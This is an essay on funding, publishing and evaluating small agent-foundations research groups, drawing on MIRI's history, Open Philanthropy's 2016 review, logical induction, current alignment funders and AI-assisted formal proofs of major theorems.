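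Bourgon describes 2021 and 2022 as years of looking for better plans. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. He writes that when an old MIRI strategy turns out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it and move on. That principle suits an organisation that wants to reduce a risk by any means available, but it is alarming for a theory team that the organisation employs. Between 2013 and 2023, MIRI kept no main research strategy for longer than about four years, while three of the four historical groups took nine years or more to produce something that outsiders valued.

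The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI called the team's work stellar but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored it, no longer expected such research to yield significant results in time. According to Bourgon, both also thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserve. If each researcher cost $200,000 a year, keeping ten for another year would have taken an eighth of the reserve and left roughly the two years of funding that MIRI likes to hold.

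The leaders' argument is consistent, because if the theory needs fifteen years and the world has five, the money is better spent on getting the world more time. But people outside MIRI pointed out that a pause in AI development is valuable because researchers can use the extra time. One commenter on the newsletter asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause wouldn't at least host research on the problems it thinks must be solved. A MIRI staff member, who thought it good that the research existed, answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

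People inside MIRI disagreed as well. A note attached to Bourgon's update argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators decide what to measure. Most of MIRI's researchers gave forecasts in the autumn of 2023, and the median was nine years until artificial general intelligence. That is a short time, but longer than the five years or so that Haavelmo's essay took from the first discussions to publication.

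The best argument for the split was that the team would be better off outside MIRI. One person drafted an open letter against closing the team, but dropped the idea after talking to its members. Another observed that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now support the research. Both points are reasonable, but they assume that the researchers could still get funding after they left.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The process leading to his team's closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting took more. If five people each lose six months this way, a field with very few researchers loses two and a half years of work.

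Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay a creator every month. Somebody soon took the $500 tier, and one reader urged him to add a $10,000 tier, enough for a full salary. He preferred this to regularly justifying his work in applications. Patrons ask for no deliverables, but they can cancel at any time, so nobody can rely on their payments to hire a colleague. AFFINE tried to raise money for several of the former team members together but raised very little.

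Von Foerster's laboratory closed when its sponsors changed their rules, and MIRI's team lost its place when its host changed its mind. A second grant protects a group if a sponsor changes its rules, but not if its host changes its mind. To protect itself from the host, the group needs an agreement made while the two are still on good terms. Donors can restrict their gifts to the group so that the host can't spend them on something else, and the agreement can let the group take unspent money with it when it leaves. The host can also promise a year's notice, which requires a reserve of $1 million for five people who cost $200,000 a year each. This notice is similar to the payment that helped the lemonade sellers, and a little like the two years that Howard Hughes gives to investigators it doesn't renew.

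### What today's money comes with

Resolution has far more money than MIRI ever spent in a year. Its base grant of $108 million comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same funder supplied $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI reported receiving in 2020. A further $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. It also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers.

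How long the money lasts depends on how fast the organisation grows. Suppose each member costs $500,000 a year, including computing. The base grant would then support 40 people for 5.4 years or 80 people for 2.7. With the conditional money as well, 80 people could work for four years.

The published conditions don't require a theorem by a certain date, which fits Manso's advice. However, they reward growth itself, and another year spent thinking about a definition doesn't help a director meet a hiring target. Coefficient Giving is currently the only funder. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works, so its leaders have a reason to favour work that shows this early. The agent foundations team inside Resolution should find out how much of the base grant belongs to it, and for how many years.

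The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute with other governments, companies and philanthropists, suits smaller groups. It offers grants of up to £1 million and occasionally more (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*). At £130,000 per person a year, £1 million pays for five people for about eighteen months or two people for nearly four years. If an idea takes two years to test, the team of five will run out of money before it has tested one, while the pair will have almost two years left to explore others.

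Competition for these grants is severe. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications in the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one in 13 applications succeeded, though a strong group should do much better. Most rejections came before the shortlist, and nearly six in ten shortlisted proposals were funded. Staff also helped shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets before the final decision, which is useful for a group without an administrator.

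The first-stage criteria include innovation, feasibility and actionability. The last two are hard to show when a project's first result may be a better question. Theory can still win, since the 60 projects include one by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the mathematics of incentives and information to the control of AI. But economists have already tested those tools. Reviewers have to take more on trust when a proposal aims to find out what a goal is and there is no agreed method for doing so.

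A new group of five would do best to ask for at least four years of funding, enough to test two ideas in succession at two years each. If no funder will promise that, the group can start with two or three people and make the same money last longer. It should accept annual reviews and ask for critical ones, provided the reviewers can't end its funding over a single bad year. A second funder is worth some extra paperwork if it relies on different advisers, because two funders who consult the same people will probably lose confidence at the same time.

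### What to publish, and when

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, it kept new results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Soares gave several reasons, the most serious being that a better theory of how to aim AI might also help people build more powerful AI.

Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance whether a new idea about agents would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. A result like that is safe to give to everyone, because it makes computers more trustworthy without making them faster. Probability theory helped researchers invent the neural networks that can recognise a picture of a cat, although the theory can't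 do this by itself.

Researchers at MIRI, including Soares, found that this worry also made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from it. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had put his ideas into equations.

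Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to attract new researchers and to find out who worked well together. Visitors and scholars elsewhere would have less to criticise, donors would have less to judge, and researchers outside MIRI would miss insights they could have used. He planned to work hard on the recruiting problem but did not expect to reduce most of the other drawbacks. Even so, he thought the policy would speed up the research considerably.

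MIRI's leaders gave up on their most private research programme two years later. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with that, since ambitious research usually fails. But when Soares announced the failure, he couldn't tell whether the programme had failed because of its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders couldn't help him find out because they had never seen the work, and later groups can't learn from it which approaches to avoid.

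MIRI's published work has lasted better than its unpublished work. One employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations team a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right decision but had produced essentially nothing. The comparison shows how little remains of private research when it fails, but it isn't a fair test of secrecy, since people can only build on what they can read, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

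Demski, who had worked under the policy, came to think that secrecy slowed research by removing the feedback that public work gets. The secrecy also left him somewhat burned out. There was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen once the researchers found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each careful reader has a 5 percent chance of finding the fatal flaw in a definition, at least one of five colleagues will find it 23 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 readers will find it 92 percent of the time. Colleagues read more carefully than strangers, but they also share more assumptions, and a field that tests definitions on its own examples badly needs readers who don't share them. Secrecy also hurts the researchers if the host lets them go, because they then have to persuade funders with work that nobody outside has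 seen.

Soares's worry about dangerous results still deserves an answer. He gave part of one himself when he wrote that secrecy matters less if powerful AI is close, since a new theory then has little time to influence how companies build it. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may be only a few years away. But AI systems may now turn a published idea into working software much faster than people could in 2018. A result that suggests a better way to train or build capable systems still needs careful review before publication, though a proof that some definition of trust is inconsistent usually doesn't.

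Resolution aims to make progress on alignment or, failing that, to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. That aim fits poorly with keeping results internal, because other researchers can make little use of an obstacle they can't read about. Demski, now on its agent foundations team, hoped in 2024 to make his research more open and had begun holding some of his research calls in public. He added that this might depend on his next employer.

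A group can keep much of the freedom of private discussion without adopting MIRI's policy. Members can keep conversations and rough notes private for as long as they like. Once someone has written down a result, the group could give one named member a month to object, and publish unless that person describes a specific way it might help to build more dangerous systems. If that member objects, the group can send the draft to a dozen trusted readers and set a date to reconsider. A small readership can be enough at first, as it was for Haavelmo's essay.

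## Judging whether the group is making progress

A funder who promises a theory group four years of money will want to know before the four years are up whether the group is making progress. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made an unusually large effort to assess MIRI's progress. It concluded that MIRI had made little, but a year later it more than doubled its annual funding for MIRI.

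### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more researcher would add. It also preferred to avoid anything Paul Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

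One of the results was software by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that lets a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs. The rest concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. They were two finished papers, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a rough draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and a new result, logical induction, that MIRI had not written up.

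Two of the advisors read each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why MIRI thought it would make AI safer. No outside academic saw logical induction, because there was no paper yet and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, but Dewey and Christiano reviewed a presentation of it. The staff and advisors then spent a day comparing their impressions.

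Most reviewers found the work competent but unimpressive, with the exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's software. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought that any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, and did not expect it to lead to significant further work. According to Open Philanthropy, its advisors thought the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially better.

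They also generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten of those years have passed and companies still build their strongest systems with deep learning, so this judgement matters more now than it did then.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic advisor. It also wanted more variety in the field, gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early, and thought it owed MIRI's staff something for their time. Even after the experts had spent so much time on the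 review, it felt that someone could make a case for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

### MIRI's reply and its forecasts

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable, but answered that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" had led directly to logical induction. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations, so the probabilities of two statements it has identified as mutually exclusive never add up to more than 100 percent. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from frequencies to give each possible digit of π the same probability. MIRI was surprised that the simple ways of doing these two things didn't fit together.

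One of Open Philanthropy's advisors was unenthusiastic about "Inductive Coherence" but wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting and might turn into something exciting. The remark is easy to miss among many pages of criticism, but it was a better forecast than the prediction that nothing much would follow.

The outside reviewers had to say how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. In comments that Soares attached to his reply, Yudkowsky thought that difficulty was a poor guide to progress. He saw a hard proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused, and expected the most useful ideas to have a core so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Fry's best example of a valuable idea at Bell Labs supports this view, even though the view is convenient for anyone whose results look easy.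 The idea needed only school trigonometry. Deriving a result from a clear question is also often much easier than finding the question.

Before the reviews began, Soares had given Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the outside reviewers would say.

| Work | Bad | Middling | Good | What the outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's software | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone |
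| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear enough, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds little, and the proofs have gaps |

MIRI said that the reviews mostly matched these predictions, which it had made with low confidence. The Brier score is a standard way to check such a claim. For each forecast it is

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to each verdict and $o_i$ is 1 for the verdict that came true and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If the three verdicts were good, middling and bad, in the order of the table, Soares averages 0.76. Someone who gave every verdict one chance in three would have scored 0.67. Counting "Asymptotic Convergence" as middling would improve his average to 0.62, and three papers are too few to judge anyone's forecasting. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found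 serious technical flaws. One reviewer did report several problems in the proofs of "Asymptotic Convergence", and Jessica Taylor, one of its authors, then posted clarifications.

A more basic problem with the forecasts was that MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress, because reviewers would not have time for the conversations they needed. If that was right, neither the lukewarm reviews nor MIRI's correct prediction of them was evidence about its progress, since a group that had made no progress would have predicted the same thing.

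The choice of papers didn't help, because the five left out the solution to the grain of truth problem, which used reflective oracles. Soares thought that solution had at least a 40 percent chance of a good outside review, better than any of the papers in the table.

### Logical induction

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the written version of logical induction six days after MIRI announced the grant. Logical induction addresses the uncertainty that can remain when a person knows exactly what a program does but working out its output takes too long. For example, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd.

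Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the perfect reasoner with one that sets prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day *n*, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow process keeps proving new theorems, while traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader is any strategy whose trades a computer can work out in polynomial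 time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Each day, the value of a trader's holdings depends on which unproved statements turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if, across all the possibilities the proofs so far leave open, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor but rises without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

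Suppose a reasoner prices both a statement and its opposite at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1 whichever is true, so it gains 20 cents and can repeat the trade every day. To avoid being exploited, the reasoner must, over time, bring the sum of the two prices to $1, even if nobody ever settles the statement.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for larger and larger *n*. About one share in ten pays out, so a trader who sells them makes an average of 10 cents on each. If the trader risks only a small part of its money at a time and waits for proofs to settle its earlier bets, its wealth grows without limit. At 10 cents, no trader can profit unless the digits contain a pattern that an efficient program could find. So a logical inductor learns to assign each of these statements a probability of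 10 percent. The same condition thus produces both abilities that MIRI had struggled to combine.

Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that satisfies the condition. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), it finds its prices by brute force, trying fractions until it is close to an equilibrium. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is far too slow to use, most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't choose what to think about.

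Garrabrant and colleagues had better tests than agent foundations usually has. They admit that it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. So they collected requirements others had proposed since at least 1950, and proved that many of them follow from their one condition. Logicians and statisticians had set most of these tests long before MIRI existed, although Garrabrant and colleagues chose which ones to list.

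Outsiders noticed the result quickly. Soares had predicted that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar calibre, would be at least a little excited if he saw the two earlier papers together. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) described the combined result and hoped that mathematicians, economists and AI researchers would give it the attention it deserved. In a comment on the post, Matt Leifer objected that the problem wasn't real. He argued that a rational person need only refuse bets that they *believe* are certain to lose, so nobody has to be sure of a theorem they haven't recognised as one. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell anyone how confident to be in a theorem before it is proved, which logical induction is meant to do.

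### One enthusiastic reader

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the sum it had decided against the year before. It had planned an in-depth reassessment after two years, but made the grant sooner because of a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and was generally considered outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone like that who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

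The balance of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

The first reviewers seem to have judged the individual papers reasonably, since Soares agreed with much of what they wrote. But they read the papers separately, and the papers' value lay largely in how they conflicted with each other. The best result of the period came a few months too late to be reviewed by outsiders. A group's apparent quality can therefore depend heavily on the month in which a funder evaluates it.

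The record of ARPA-E's programme directors suggests that giving one enthusiast so much weight is defensible, but a funder who does this has to count how many people it asks. Suppose one strong researcher in twenty would love even a mediocre result. An enthusiastic review is good evidence if the funder asks only one person, but if it asks ten, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will love a mediocre result.

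The grant was also for general support, even though the praise was for one piece of agent foundations work. MIRI started its new and mostly private research programme in the same year, so some of the money given because of logical induction probably paid for work the reviewer had never seen.

### Who has used logical induction since

Of these later works, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* most clearly uses logical induction, which it calls the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. It discusses how logical induction markets can price statements that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues had pointed out that a logical inductor doesn't make decisions, and Oesterheld (2023) addresses this gap in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In this theory, a rational agent keeps testing every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and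 follows those that deliver the high rewards they predict. The theory also covers games between such agents.

An AI agent may have to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before it can prove anything about that program. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one answer to this practical problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) lists the logical induction paper in its references, but a listing is much weaker evidence of use.

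Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) don't think the underlying problem is solved. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, they write that philosophers still have no fully satisfying framework for computable probabilities over the statements of arithmetic. They want one fixed set of probabilities that a computer can calculate. This doesn't contradict the logical induction paper, because a computer can calculate a logical inductor's prices for each day but not the final prices they approach.

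Ten years on, other researchers have extended, explained and built on logical induction, which is more than the 2016 reviewers expected from the papers behind it. It is harder to find someone outside the subject who has used it to settle a separate question of their own, so by that stricter test it is a partial success. Nobody has yet shown that it makes any AI system safer.

### What citation counts miss

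A funder might prefer to avoid all this reading and count citations. For a group of five, the numbers are too small. Suppose one theory paper in twenty eventually becomes well known and the group writes four papers a year. After three years it has written twelve, and the chance that none of them will ever become well known is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

More than half of normal groups would therefore have no well-known paper from that period, even if the funder could see the final counts.

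The funder can't judge the group's progress from citations, because recognition is slow, as it was for Haavelmo's essay, and citation databases miss forum posts. The disruption index is too unstable to use in a field this small.

A small group can also accumulate citations without any outside readers. If it writes twelve papers and each cites all the earlier ones, the group will have 66 citations from its own work. This doesn't require cheating, since people who develop a theory together have good reason to cite their earlier papers.

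### How much a silence should count

Most years will bring no important result, and a funder has to decide how worried to be about the group as a whole. The research manager faces a similar question about a single line of work.

Suppose a good group produces a result that outsiders recognise at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a poor group at 0.05 a year. These rates are purely illustrative. If results arrive at random, a good group has a chance of $e^{-0.3t}$ of producing nothing in *t* years. For a funder who started with a probability *p* that the group was good, the probability after *t* silent years is

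$$\frac{p\,e^{-0.3t}}{p\,e^{-0.3t} + (1-p)\,e^{-0.05t}}$$

If a group starts with even odds of being good, three years without a result lower the probability that it is good to about 0.32. That is a real warning, but a rule that closed every group after three years without a result would also close 41 percent of the good ones.

The answer depends heavily on how productive a good group is. In the table, the poor group's rate stays at 0.05 a year and the starting odds are even.

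| Rate of a good group | After 1 silent year | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 a year | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| 0.3 a year | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 a year | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 a year | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A rate of 0.3 means an average wait of just over three years, and a rate of 0.1 means ten. Of the four historical groups, only Bohr's had a result that outsiders valued within three years of its founding, so the lower rows may be more realistic for new theory. At the rates in those rows, a funder can learn almost nothing from three years without a result.

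Slow recognition weakens the evidence further. If outsiders take two years to recognise a result, three years without a recognised result are evidence only about the group's first year, and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.44 instead of 0.32. Without that delay, a funder who started out 80 percent confident should still be 65 percent confident after three years with no result, and one who started at 20 percent should be at 11 percent. Exactly one recognised result in three years raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.74.

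A funder also has to consider what else the money could buy. At a probability of 0.32, the current group should produce an average of 0.13 results a year, while a new group with even odds should produce 0.175. If the new group spends its first year hiring and settling in, though, the current group is slightly ahead after three years, with 0.39 expected results against 0.35. After five years the new group is ahead, with 0.70 against 0.65. These differences are small, so whether five other suitable people exist should matter more.

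### A review that a small group could use

Results are too rare to judge the group by, so the funder needs evidence that arrives sooner. The procedure below borrows from the 2016 review and tries to fix its flaws, but nobody has used the whole procedure. People can game every part, usually without thinking of themselves as cheating.

The evaluation begins before the grant does, when the group writes down what it expects to know by certain dates and how likely it thinks each outcome is. For the problem of trusting a successor, it might forecast a 40 percent chance of finding a rule that meets the first three conditions within two years. The easiest way to game this is to predict things that are nearly certain, or that would also happen to a poor group, such as the lukewarm reviews MIRI forecast. To prevent this, the funder can ask a sceptic to put probabilities on the same statements, and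 score only those where the sceptic and the group disagree substantially.

Next the group and the funder agree on a few questions that a new concept should settle. The open problems at the ends of sections in Levine's survey are good models. One concerns FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate. A version that gives up after proofs of length *k* also cooperates with its copy once *k* is large enough, but nobody has a practical figure for how large. Levine asks for that figure and suggests starting with a table of the smallest *k* that works for two particular programs, which anybody could check.

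A group can game this by choosing questions it has already answered privately, or by shaping its definitions to fit the list, so outsiders should write at least half of the questions. The group can now also check whether a current AI model can answer a question without the new concept. If it can, answering that question is no evidence that the concept was needed. The group should be free to replace a question as long as it records why, since Haavelmo did his best work after dropping one of his topics.

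Once the group has published something, the funder can look for outside users. A user is someone whose argument would fail without one of the group's concepts. This excludes most citations and anyone who mentions the concept only as background. In a field this small, the group can easily find a friend, such as a former fellow or a grateful visitor, to write a paper. The agreement should therefore define an outsider, for instance as someone whom neither the group nor its host has paid in the past three years.

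Impossibility results should count as much as positive ones. Mercier and colleagues prove a useful one about a well-known framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. They use a classical theorem of Alfred Tarski to show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no computer can calculate them. They then identify the assumptions responsible and try a weaker framework. But someone who only wants credit can prove that an approach nobody was considering is impossible, or add conditions until nothing can meet them. The reviewers should ask who would otherwise have tried the approach, and whether the result still holds when they remove each condition in turn.

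Reviewers also need time with the authors. In 2016 the outside academics had only the papers, and several of their objections were about motives that a conversation could have explained. Three reviewers who each spend 40 hours would together spend only a little more time than Dewey did. If every member of a group of five gives them eight hours, that takes less than half a percent of the group's working year. A charming or confident author might persuade reviewers of things that aren't true, so each reviewer should write a verdict before the conversations and another afterwards, and the funder should see both. A reviewer who has changed their mind should be able to explain why to a colleague who has never met the authors.

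These verdicts should rate quality and relevance separately, because a single mark would hide any difference between them. The 2017 reviewer changed Open Philanthropy's view of how good the mathematics was, but Open Philanthropy still doubted whether such mathematics would help with AI safety.

Finally, the group needs conditions for stopping. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that to renew its support after two years, it would probably need a stronger case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new positive impact. Almost anything could satisfy the last condition. In 2024 MIRI's leaders ended their team because they had lost hope in the approach, without using any test that the team had agreed to.

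For a four-year grant, a reasonable condition would be that support ends if all of the following hold at the end of the fourth year:

1. No outsider has used any of the group's concepts.
2. The group has settled none of the agreed questions, and hasn't shown that any of them is impossible to settle.
3. Its forecasts have done no better than the sceptic's.
4. No reviewer who has talked to the authors at length wants the work to continue.

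The last point deliberately lets a single champion save a group, because one good reader was right to see promise in logical induction. It also gives the group a reason to look for a friendly reviewer, so the funder should choose the reviewers at the start and not add more if the verdicts are disappointing. The group can also game the list by producing a token result in the final months. The funder can cheat too, by adding requirements once it has lost interest, so both sides should leave a signed copy of the list with a third party.

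### The Alignment Journal

Finding reviewers is hard for a single funder, and a new journal may make it easier. The Alignment Journal plans to start with foundational research, including the theory of agents, because machine learning conferences often have no suitable reviewers for it. It intends to pay reviewers and publish their names. Each accepted paper will come with a "reviewer abstract", in which the reviewers describe the paper's intended audience, contributions and weaknesses. A funder who can't follow the mathematics would find this abstract much more useful than a citation count.

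As of its latest announcement, the Alignment Journal was accepting papers by invitation only and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. A group should check that submissions have opened before relying on the journal. It has eight senior editors, including Kosoy, and seven advisors, including Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. It asks for work on agent foundations and for more negative results, including attempts at a definition that failed for a reason the author can explain. Papers must be correct, improve understanding, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Since computers can check more and more proofs, reviewers should be able to spend most of their time on the last two criteria.

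The journal relies on experts who know each other, a weakness it shares with every other source of expert opinion in this field. Irving co-founded Resolution and Christiano founded ARC, so both have close ties to groups that might submit papers, although as advisors they don't normally handle papers. Reviewers can nominate themselves for a particular manuscript, which will attract both people who understand it and people who like its authors. Publishing reviewers' names discourages favouritism but may also make honest criticism harder. Low-quality submissions are another risk. Riedel, one of the two managing editors, expects to reject these by hand at first, whether or not an AI system wrote them, and to need automated tools if the journal grows.

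Papers on decision theory or on probabilities for mathematical statements could also go to the *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*. It opened in August, covers both subjects and charges authors nothing, according to LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026). Its reviewers are less likely to be friends of the group, but they will judge whether a paper is good philosophy, not whether it helps with AI safety.

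Neither journal can replace the funder's own review, because an editor judges one paper at a time, and the two papers behind logical induction looked weak when people read them separately. The Alignment Journal has also announced main funding for only its first year, so renewal of a four-year grant should not depend on the journal's decisions.

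## Dividing the work between researchers and AI systems

A theory group can now hand most of its proofs to AI systems. These systems can prove hard theorems and write the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But foundational work also involves deciding what to prove and finding the right definitions, and there is much less evidence that AI does those things well.

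### Fermat in eleven days, Riemann in six weeks

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number larger than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it skips steps that experts find obvious and relies on centuries of earlier results. Before a computer can check it, someone has to write all of that out. Mathematicians expected the job to take years. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, did it in 11 days with dozens of Claude agents.

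In Anthropic's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, people contributed almost no mathematics. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the AI agents which part to finish first. The agents proved 29,511 theorems in the course of proving Fermat's.

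Earlier attempts failed, even though the agents could already write proofs. The agents lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others at Columbia designed. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of which theorem depends on which, so an agent can see what is still open, pick one piece, and look up what others have proved. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it reasoned about a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

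The agents produced about six billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models generate. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, the same as employing a researcher for nine months at $200,000 a year.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he saw how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied much of the argument and by the end had "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result he drew on, to 16 November.

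Earlier in the year, Anthropic had let Claude attempt the same problem. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents check its approaches, while the people watching did little more than encourage it. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result on a related question. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the second attempt succeeded, but by then Claude also had OpenAI's result to build on.

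Everyone knew in advance what a proof of either theorem would have to show, but a group looking for a theory of trust between agents doesn't start with a statement to prove.

### From a confusion to a theorem that someone can use

Foundational work begins when somebody notices a confusion. Researchers then propose a definition that might clear it up, state a theorem using that definition, prove the theorem, check that the formal statement captures the original idea, and apply the result. They go back and forth between these stages, and AI is much better at some than at others.

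The evidence is weakest that AI systems can do the first step, choosing a problem. People chose Fermat's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and both were already famous. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts that a colleague suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who used Claude to disprove it in July. AI systems can list puzzles about agency on request, but none of these cases shows an AI system finding a puzzle as useful as the five-and-ten problem. The closest case is the first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced a new result that Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct.

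The agents in the Fermat project wrote many definitions, but they were translating concepts that mathematicians already used. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads an effort to formalise the proof by hand, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement, only what formalisation can now do. Claude came closer to invention in the Riemann proof, where it suggested a surprising construction, though it was working towards a fixed goal.

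Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. When they launched in June, they wrote that AI systems lack the judgement of the best human researchers. The Riemann proof appeared five months later, and until that week forecasters had expected it around 2035. AI's current limits are therefore a poor basis for a five-year staffing plan.

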